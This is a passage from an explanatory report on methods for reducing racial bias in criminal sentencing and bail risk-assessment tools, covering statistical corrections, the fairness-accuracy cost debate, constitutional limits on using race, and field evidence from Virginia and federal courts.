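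A developer can also weight outcomes, one of the possible remedies in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). Suppose 60% of group A but only 40% of group B have no recorded rearrest, and there is good evidence that the true rates are equal. Giving each person in B without a rearrest a weight of 2.25 raises their weighted share of the group to 60%. If the true rates differ, this weight makes the tool underestimate B's risk.

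### Constraining the training

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Constrained training also requires some measure of fairness, or adds a penalty for falling short of it:

total = error rate + λ × error gap

The developer sets λ, which determines how much extra error is acceptable to close the gap. Say one model is wrong about 30% of people with a gap of 20 points, and another is wrong about 33% with a gap of 5 points. With λ at 0.1, the totals (error plus λ times the gap) are 0.32 and 0.335, so the program picks the first model. With λ at 0.3, they are 0.36 and 0.345, so it picks the second. The choice switches when λ is 0.2. The right value depends on how a court weighs a less equal tool against a less accurate one, so statistics can't determine it.

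The method needs enough people with known outcomes in each group. If a group has only 30 non-reoffenders, the program may reduce accuracy to close a gap that exists only by chance. A constraint equalizes error rates only among people with known outcomes, so the groups' rates may still differ when all defendants are included.

### Recalibrating by group

To recalibrate a tool, the developer takes cases from outside the training data, sorts each group into bands by score, and replaces the scores in each band with that band's reoffending rate. Two men with the same answers on every item can then get very different probabilities. For example, if the federal PATTERN tool rated both men low risk, a Black man's recalibrated risk would be about 30% and a Native American man's about 56%.

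Estimating a rate of 56% to within 5 points takes about 380 people in a single score band. A group of 50 spread over five bands would have about 10 in each, so recalibration would mostly adjust the scores to random variation, as may have happened in the hospital experiments.

The case for separate scores is best established for gender. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime, so a gender-neutral score can overestimate their risk. Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions use gender-specific tools for this reason.

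They also warn that calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank could score applicants only by neighborhood, ignoring their income and credit history. If minority and white applicants in each neighborhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank would turn away reliable minority applicants who live in risky areas. A sentencing tool could likewise overstate the risk of safe defendants by leaving out whatever distinguishes them from their neighbors. Recalibration also can't correct a biased label, because it matches the scores to recorded arrests.

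### Separate cut-offs and lotteries

The simplest correction leaves the scores alone and changes the cut-off for a high-risk rating. Wheeler, in *Balancing False Positives*, provides computer code for this. It plots the false positive rate that each possible cut-off would produce for each race, and the developer reads off the cut-offs at which the rates match. With invented figures:

| Cut-off | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B |
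|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 22% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 60% | 14% | 7% |

A cut-off of 60% for group A and 50% for group B gives both groups a rate of 14%. This correction requires only the scores and the outcomes, so a court could apply it to a commercial tool without knowing the tool's secret formula. But a defendant with a 55% risk would be rated high risk in group B and not in group A.

A short points scale may have no pair of cut-offs that match exactly. If the target for group A were 20%, the developer could reach it by applying the 50% cut-off to a random 55% of the group's members and the 60% cut-off to the rest. Given the objections to randomized corrections, a court would do better to accept a small mismatch than to decide part of a sentence at random.

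### Berk's proposal to train on white offenders only

The criminologist and statistician Richard Berk has developed a correction that gives up representative data. Many critics argue that police have inflated Black people's arrest records. To address this, Berk trains the model only on white offenders and then applies it to Black offenders as if they were white.

In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Berk and Elzarka (2019) tried a first version on 300,000 people at arraignment. This is the hearing at which a magistrate decides whether to release someone after an arrest, so the evidence concerns bail. Leaving Black people out of the training data created a disparity in the forecasts. A model trained on everyone forecast a violent arrest for 12% of both white and Black offenders, while a model trained only on white offenders forecast one for 9% of white and 16%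 of Black offenders.

Berk and Elzarka then tried to allow for heavier policing by replacing the number of prior arrests with its square root for Black offenders, but this raised their figure to 21%. Giving less weight to violent rearrests during training worked better, and the model then forecast violence for 3% of white and 5% of Black offenders. However, it missed more than 90% of the people in each group who were rearrested for violence, up from 77% for white and 72% for Black offenders.

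A later version adjusts Black offenders' records before the model scores them. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) change each record as little as possible while making the Black group's records as a whole look like the white group's. If three Black offenders have 2, 4 and 6 prior arrests and three white offenders have 1, 2 and 4, the method changes 2 to 1, 4 to 2 and 6 to 4. The squared changes add up to 9, less than for any other pairing. The real method adjusts 21 variables at once. It might treat an 18-year-old with three robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 as a 20-year-old with one robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16.

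This model treated a missed violent arrest as eight times as bad as a false alarm, so it forecast violence often. Before the adjustment, it did so for 28% of white and 41% of Black offenders, although only 7.5% and 11% had a violent arrest within 21 months. To compare the groups after the adjustment, the researchers let the model name one or both outcomes, aiming to include the true one 95% of the time:

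| Forecast | White offenders | Black offenders, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% |
| Could be either | 39% | 43% |

This near-equality shows that the adjustment worked as designed, but it is not evidence that the forecasts are right. Once the two groups' records look alike, any model, even a very bad one, will give them similar forecasts.

Berk and colleagues accept that the tool will no longer be calibrated. They argue that recorded arrests can't test its fairness, because nobody can observe how often Black offenders would be arrested if police treated them as white. This is consistent, but it also means nobody could tell from the records whether the correction had gone too far. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) present a weighted variant in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*.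 It relies on the assumption that Black and white offenders with the same record have the same chance of arrest, which they call implausible, and they concede that the variant might underestimate Black offenders' risk.

White offenders' scores stay the same, so Berk and colleagues describe the proposal as making one group better off without making the other worse off. That description leaves out the victims of any additional crime. Berk and Elzarka acknowledge this problem, noting that the city had more than 350 homicides in 2018 and that 92% of the victims were Black.

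The premise also seems to fit drug offenses better than violence, the outcome these models forecast. In the incidents Fogliato and colleagues studied, police made arrests more often when the violent offender was white. The proposal's practical advantage is that a developer could use it when Black offenders' outcomes are missing, as long as their records are available.

### When a constraint can recover the truth

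A constraint usually reduces accuracy because it rules out the model that fits the data best. But if the labels are biased, that model may not be the most accurate. Blum and Stangl proved that in some circumstances, training with a constraint produces the model that the developer would have chosen with correct labels.

Suppose, under their assumptions, that half of each group has a safe-looking record, and that 20% of those people reoffend, compared with 80% of the other half. The best rule rates only the first half low risk and is wrong about 20% of each group. Now suppose that group B makes up a fifth of the data, and that the data wrongly lists half of B's non-reoffenders as reoffenders. Then 60% of the people in B with safe-looking records appear to have reoffended, so ordinary training rates everyone in B high risk and is wrong about half of them.

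The developer then adds a constraint called equal opportunity, which here requires the tool to rate the same share of recorded non-reoffenders low risk in each group. This is equivalent to equal false positive rates. The best rule meets this condition even in the biased file, rating 80% of recorded non-reoffenders low risk in both groups, because the false records removed the same proportion of B's non-reoffenders from each half. Rating everyone in B high risk would make B's share zero, so the tool would have to rate everyone in A high risk too. Because that would raise the recorded error for the whole file from 23% to 45%, constrained training produces the best rule instead.

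The proof assumes that both groups truly reoffend at the same rate, that group A's labels are correct, that group A is large enough and that the developer has unlimited data. It also allows the tool to use a separate rule for each group. Equalizing both error rates, or the share of each group rated high risk, recovers the best rule in a narrower range of cases. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the most accurate model in the class is fair and meets a technical robustness condition.

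Arrest data do not fit these assumptions well. Police miss many offenses in every group, so A's labels also contain errors, typically reoffenders recorded as non-reoffenders. If the groups' true rates differ, the constraint can also make the model less accurate about who actually reoffends. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that fairness constraints can't generally fix problems in the data. This doesn't contradict Blum and Stangl, because their method works when the developer already knows what form the bias takes, and a developer can't learn that from arrest records alone.

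### The dispute over cost

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known estimate of how much a fairness requirement reduces public safety. It uses the Broward County data to compare rules that would each detain 30% of defendants before trial. The safest rule detains the people with the highest estimated risk, whatever their race. If the rule must instead detain the same share of each race, the paper estimates that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime and that about 17% of the people detained would be low-risk defendants whom the safest rule would have released.

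The loss comes from detaining a lower-risk defendant in place of a higher-risk one. If a court releases a Black defendant with a 35% risk of violence and instead detains a white defendant with a 20% risk, the expected number of violent offenders on release rises by 0.15. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can harm both groups in this way, because courts detain low-risk people from one group and release high-risk people from the other, who often return to neighborhoods where their own group lives. They generally prefer using the most accurate risk estimates and a single cut-off for everyone.

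In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, the law professor Ignacio Cofone and the information systems researcher Warut Khern-am-nuai reply that these estimates wrongly judge accuracy by arrests rather than by crime. If arrests are biased against Black people, a correction that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may leave it as good or better at predicting crime. They also cite research showing that many models can usually achieve the same accuracy, so a developer may be able to find a fairer one without losing accuracy.

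Their main evidence is the disparate impact ratio, which was 0.48 in the COMPAS data and 0.37 in a model they trained on those data. This means Black people were about 2.1 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the data and about 2.7 times as likely in the model's predictions. The researchers conclude that such models amplify the bias in arrests.

The experiment does not show this, because the model was trained on COMPAS scores, not on rearrests. The appendix describes the outcome as the score from 1 to 10, divided into high and low. The ratio of 0.48 therefore describes Northpointe's finished scores, and the 0.37 describes a model that imitates them. The racial gap of 12% to 19% is also based on COMPAS scores, although the article in one place calls it a gap in reoffending.

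Converting scores into yes-or-no predictions can produce this kind of amplification by itself. Suppose that, among people with the same criminal record, COMPAS rated 60% of Black people and 40% of white people as high risk. A model that always predicted the more common rating for each group would rate all of the Black people and none of the white people as high risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then corrected their model in two ways. One required equal shares of each group to be rated low risk, and the other required equal error rates. They reported accuracy against the COMPAS score and separately published counts of rearrests within two years, from which the last two rows follow:

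| Measured against | Constraint | Black people, before and after | Others, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | Equal shares | 76% → 53% | 82% → 78% |
| COMPAS score | Equal error rates | 74% → 69% | 80% → 82% |
| Rearrest | Equal shares | 73% → 59% | 76% → 72% |
| Rearrest | Equal error rates | 75% → 74% | 78% → 78% |

The model with equal shares achieved equality by rating almost everyone low risk, including 607 of 621 Black people and 614 of 623 others. It missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest. A court could get nearly the same result by not using the tool. Racial bias in arrests can't fully explain the increase in missed rearrests, because the number also rose among people who were not Black, from 124 to 171.

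The model with equal error rates supports their case better. It cut wrongful high-risk ratings from 141 to 39 and narrowed the gap in false positive rates from 17 points to 5, but missed rearrests rose from 151 to 261. Overall accuracy stayed near 76% because the model had replaced one kind of error with the other. A judge would welcome that change if they worried more about needless imprisonment than about new victims.

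The general argument is right that accuracy measured against a biased label can't settle the question, but these results don't show that fairness involves no real loss of accuracy. That would require knowing how many of the missed arrests reflected real crimes, and the researchers have no measure of offending.

Field evidence suggests that correcting a model sometimes reduces its accuracy very little. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied how agencies allocate limited resources and found negligible trade-offs across several policy areas, budgets, time periods and group sizes. The team had found a similar result in an earlier study of social services meant to keep people out of jail in Los Angeles. This is plausible when a program has few places and many people with about the same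 need, since replacing one person with another loses little accuracy. But a mortgage study that Khern-am-nuai co-wrote found that a correction lowered accuracy by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants.

The 9% figure from Broward County is not a general estimate of the trade-off involved in making predictions fairer. A developer has to measure that trade-off for each tool, and should report changes in wrongful high-risk ratings and missed crimes separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide large changes in both.

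### Using race in a score under the US Constitution

American courts apply strict scrutiny when a government treats people differently by race. The government must show that its use of race is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A tool that ignores race but produces unequal results gets much less scrutiny, because the Constitution forbids only purposeful discrimination. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a Black man's death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death penalty. The Constitution therefore does not generally require a court to correct an error gap, and it may forbid some corrections.

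The law on using race has become stricter since much of the research on fairness appeared. In 2018, Corbett-Davies and Goel could cite race-conscious college admissions as a use of race that the courts allowed. The Supreme Court rejected such admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). It recognized only a few compelling interests, such as remedying specific, identified cases of illegal discrimination, and a general wish to offset inequality in society is not one of them.

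Recalibrating scores by race also faces a legal obstacle at sentencing. In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), the Supreme Court condemned expert testimony that a defendant was more likely to be violent because he was Black. Recalibrating a model to raise Native American men's scores would come close to the same reasoning, even if it made the scores more accurate.

The corrections differ in how directly they use race:

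| Correction | Race in development | Race in scoring a defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No, if everyone gets the same formula |
| Constrained training | Yes | No, if everyone gets the same formula |
| Recalibration by group | Yes | Yes |
| Separate cut-offs or lotteries | Yes | Yes |
| Berk's adjusted records | Yes | Yes |

The first two have the best chance in court. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai rely on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argued in 2020 that using race to decide which other factors belong in an algorithm is not necessarily unequal treatment. For example, a developer might discover that old drug arrests predict little for Black defendants and remove them from everyone's score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that undoing a bias the algorithm has amplified is not affirmative action, but that argument depends on their doubtful finding about amplification. A court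 might also object to the racial purpose behind a formula that looks neutral.

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would face an equal-protection challenge, but they think it might survive, partly because white offenders' scores do not change. A white defendant could still point out that a Black defendant with an identical record got a lower score, and courts often consider unequal treatment an injury in itself.

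Courts apply a less demanding test to gender, though the government still needs a very strong justification for using it. In *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that COMPAS could consider gender because this made the scores more accurate. But Loomis objected on due process grounds, not equal protection, so the decision did not settle whether using gender violates equal protection.

None of the Supreme Court decisions above involved a statistical sentencing score, so it is unclear how they apply to one. A state that wanted to use race in scoring would probably have to show that race-neutral alternatives had failed, including collecting better data, using different variables, predicting a less biased outcome and raising the cut-off for everyone.

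## Testing the tool in court and deciding whether to keep it

Better data and bias correction both change the score, but a judge decides what to do with it. Suppose a tool recommends probation for 500 of 1,000 white defendants and 400 of 1,000 Black defendants. Judges accept 50% of the recommendations for white defendants and 40% of those for Black defendants, so 250 white and 160 Black defendants get probation. The developer then collects better data, and the new tool recommends probation for 500 people in each group. If judges behave as before, 250 white and 200 Black defendants get probation. The gap falls from 90 people to 50, and the remaining 50 are due to judges accepting a smaller share of the recommendations for Black defendants.

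### How judges used Virginia's tool

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set out to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, as Stevenson and Doleac (2019) explain in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. If a defendant's risk score is low enough, an official checks a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front of the judge's worksheet. The judge can decline the recommendation without giving a written reason, because the usual sentence still complies with the state's guidelines.

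A Tulane University team led by the management scientist Yi-Jen Ho studied more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in which judges used the tool. According to the university's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), the tool's recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average and reduced the difference between men's and women's sentences.

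The racial difference remained because judges rejected the recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. Tulane University reports that Black offenders received alternatives 6% less often than similar white offenders, and that their jail terms averaged a month longer.

Ho also concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge accepted a recommended alternative to incarceration, compared with about 26% when the judge incarcerated them instead. This comparison can't show that following the tool caused the difference, because judges may have jailed the people who looked most dangerous for reasons the score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac used a stronger design, comparing people just below and just above the cut-off, who are nearly alike except for the recommendation. They found that incarceration lowered reoffending for up to seven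 years after sentencing, a period that includes the time people spent locked up.

The same comparison supports Ho's main finding. People who narrowly qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But a comparison at the cut-off can't show whether the state jailed fewer people overall. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences after the tool went statewide in July 2002 with the change for defendants the tool did not cover. The difference between the two changes is the tool's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

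Researchers found no net change in incarceration or sentence length, and no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Sentences had become shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, although the legislature intended the tool only for diversion. A study of only low-risk offenders would miss this offsetting increase.

Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool widened racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The disparity grew in the courts where the tool seemed to influence judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants who had the same scores. In the appendix to a later version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer among defendants with the same score,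 guideline sentence and judge, and similar personal characteristics.

Improving the score can't remove a difference between people who have the same score. Retraining judges can't remove all of it either if some of it starts with prosecutors, who see the scores during plea negotiations. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas.

Judges may also imprison people rated low risk because they lack adequate alternatives. *Judging Risk*, another study of the Virginia tool, found that only 42% of those rated low risk received an alternative sentence, and that this rate varied very widely between judges. In its survey, a strong majority of judges said their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment.

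An appeal may not reveal uneven use of the scores. In *Brooks v. Commonwealth* (2004), a defendant challenged a guideline recommendation that his risk score had lengthened. Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld the sentence because the judge had full discretion within the legal range of 2 to 10 years. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) objects that the court never asked how much the judge had relied on the score.

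### Evidence from bail that disparities can fall

Figures from the federal courts are more encouraging, though they concern bail rather than sentencing. Lowenkamp, Skeem and Montoya (2024), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, studied 653,643 cases in which pretrial officers advised judges on whether to detain a defendant. In 2004, officers recommended detention 68% more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. By 2024, the difference had fallen to 17%.

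The courts introduced the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment in 2009. October 2011 was the first month in which officers completed it before more than half of hearings. The estimated difference dropped from 64% to 56% that month and kept falling afterward. There was no significant further drop in 2014, when the assessments began to count toward officers' official workload.

Lowenkamp and colleagues say their study can't show that the tool caused the decline. The whole federal system adopted the tool, which left no comparison group, so anything else that changed in late 2011 could be responsible. Racial disparities in state imprisonment were also falling, by about 40% between 2000 and 2020. Lowenkamp helped develop the tool, which is another reason for an independent test.

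The rise in detention may account for part of the 75%. If officers recommend detention for 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants, the Black rate is 50% higher. If both rates rise by 20 points, the Black rate is only 33% higher, although the gap is still 20 points. The drop in 2011 persisted when the researchers controlled for detention rates, but the 75% figure is not adjusted for them.

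*Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments* (Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent, 2024) reviewed 21 American studies of what happened to racial and ethnic disparities when courts and agencies used risk tools. Eight found that disparities fell or would have fallen, ten found no effect, and three found a harmful effect. In one of those three, the harm was longer sentences for low-risk white probationers. The reviewers rated only six studies as strong, seven as moderate and eight as weak. Many studies did not report the disparity before the tool was introduced, or left out people who should have been assessed.

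Sixteen of the 21 studies, including seven of the eight favorable ones, concerned decisions made before a finding of guilt. The review classifies the 2019 Virginia study as showing harm and rates it weak, partly because of questions about its statistical models. The classification of harm fits the courts where the tool had the most influence better than it fits the state as a whole.

Random assignment gives the clearest evidence of cause. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes the first randomized field trial of a risk tool's effect on judges, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 bail cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongful detention and missed reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges working without the tool. This held across race and gender. A trial of this size could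 miss a small effect, but the results give little reason to expect a large one.

The tool may have even smaller effects at sentencing than at bail. By law, a bail decision depends mainly on whether a person will return to court and stay out of trouble. A sentence also reflects blame and deterrence, so a judge has more legitimate reasons to depart from a prediction.

### When equally accurate models disagree

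A test also has to measure how much a person's score depends on which model the developer chose. Singh and Castillo (2026) studied this in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* using RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and prison conditions, which come after sentencing. They used records of 17,542 releases to build 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups, then tested the models on people released in 2019.

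Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people, but all 78 models agreed on only 70%. For the other 30%, the models disagreed on average as much as if about 64 had made one prediction and 14 the other. Most of these people had scores near the cut-off. One sound model could rate a defendant like them high-risk and another could rate him low-risk from the same record.

Cooper and colleagues found more disagreement in the COMPAS data, where models split about evenly on nearly a quarter of people. One possible reason is that Singh and Castillo accepted only models that had small error gaps and could never raise a person's score for making progress in rehabilitation.

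The proposed rule gives each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces, so a high-risk rating requires all of them to agree. In the test, this rule wrongly flagged 28% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the basic model. It missed 31% of those who did reoffend, up from 17%. The proposal justifies this trade-off by the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favor. At sentencing, that principle would support telling the judge when the models disagree and barring a high-risk label in those cases.

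A court should not judge a new tool only by the gap in error rates between groups. The largest difference in false positive rates between groups was 7.5 points with the existing RisCanvi model and 0.5 points with the lowest-score rule. But the existing model wrongly flagged only 5% of non-reoffenders, mainly because it flagged so few people that it missed 84% of those who reoffended. The lowest-score rule has more equal false positive rates and catches far more reoffenders, but it is about five times as likely as the existing model to wrongly rate a non-reoffender as high-risk.

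### A test plan for a change in data or model

Any new tool needs to be revalidated locally. After that, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same defendants for several months without showing judges the new scores. For each group, the developer compares the two versions' false positive rates, false negative rates and calibration, and counts the people whose risk category changes. Retraining the new model on resampled data shows how many of those changes depend on chance.

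The court can then introduce the new version in a few courthouses at a time, in random order, so that the others provide the comparison group that the federal study lacked. For every eligible defendant, staff should record the score, the recommendation, the guideline sentence, any plea agreement, the final sentence and the judge's reason for any override. They should include people who never got a score, because an analysis of scored defendants alone could hide selective use of the tool. In Virginia, officials completed the assessment for only about 70% of the defendants who appeared eligible.

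The court also needs to check that judges read the scores. If judges ignore them, a trial of the tool can't show the effect of using them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to Pennsylvania's sentencing tool.

Detecting a change in overrides takes many cases. Suppose judges used to grant alternatives to 42% of low-risk defendants of both races, and after the change they grant them to 42% of white and 36% of Black defendants. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the court needs about 8,400 low-risk defendants, half from before the change and half from after, with equal numbers from each race. Virginia had about 148 eligible cases a week in Stevenson and Doleac's data. If 46% were low risk, as in *Judging Risk*, the state would need more than two years to accumulate enough cases. A single county would have to pool its data with other counties.

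A sentencing commission should set the limits before the trial starts, because a developer who has seen the results can choose limits that the tool will pass. These results would justify suspending it:

| What to compare | Result that should stop the tool's use |
|---|---|
| Wrongful high-risk ratings and missed reoffenders, by group | Either rate exceeds the agreed limit in any group |
| Alternatives granted to people with the same score and guideline sentence | The racial gap widens, and stays wider after judges have to explain overrides |
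| Sentences of people with high scores | They get longer, although the law allows the tool only for diversion |
| Incarceration and reoffending, against courts without the change | Neither improves by the end of the trial |

The last rule applies even if the error gap is small. A tool that improves nothing has no benefit to set against its mistakes.

The second rule can produce a hard case. If a tool lowers the incarceration rate from 80% to 70% for white defendants and from 80% to 76% for Black defendants, it has created a racial gap, but withdrawing it would send more people of both races to jail. The court should first try to change how judges override the tool. Ho suggests prompting judges to pause and reconsider when they depart from the recommendation. Requiring a written reason would prompt them to do this and produce a record that others could check.

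### The case for abandoning prediction at sentencing

Some critics would stop using the tools regardless of the test results. *Punishing Risk* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, opposes basing sentences on statistical risk. In Richmond Law Magazine's *Numbers game*, its author calls this practice an "off-label" use of the tools and warns that it can justify more incarceration instead of less. The longer sentences for people with high scores in Virginia support the warning. In 2020, the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group, called for courts to abandon all pretrial tools because their data reflect structural racism. The objection applies equally to sentencing tools trained on arrests or convictions, and it is consistent with the argument that even accurate predictions reproduce existing inequality.

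A defendant's predicted risk can also conflict with how much blame they deserve. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, while risk tools add points for it. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the Virginia tool raised the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Judges were therefore deliberately showing mercy in many of the overrides, and a plan that treats every override as an error would discourage them from doing so.

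The Virginia tool also predicts poorly, with an AUC of 0.579, where random guessing would score 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more variables from the same records, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591. They attribute the low scores partly to how similar the defendants were, since all had been convicted of lower-level nonviolent crimes. New kinds of information might improve the predictions, but adding more of what the courts already record would help very little here.

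Defenders of the tools reply that judges already make predictions, and make them badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review experiments in which judges were swayed by arbitrary starting figures and by whether a person belonged to a different group from the judge. In New York bail cases, judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A simulation based on those cases found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while reducing racial disparities.

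Those gains apply if the algorithm makes the decision. In the randomized trial, where judges made the final decision, the tool produced no measurable improvement. In a study of 62 bail judges, a minority made more accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made better use of details that the tool lacked.

The reply is therefore stronger for bail, where the law requires judges to predict, than for sentencing, where a legislature could tell them to punish only the offense. Judges might still guess at risk privately, and in Virginia they sentenced Black defendants more harshly even without the tool. But their biases alone do not justify adding a score that leaves them in place.

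Using the score only to divert low-risk people from prison is easier to defend, because a defendant wrongly rated as higher risk loses a chance at leniency instead of getting a longer sentence. But this limit is hard to enforce. Virginia's worksheet has a box that is checked for people who qualify and left empty for those who do not, and a judge can treat the empty box as a warning.
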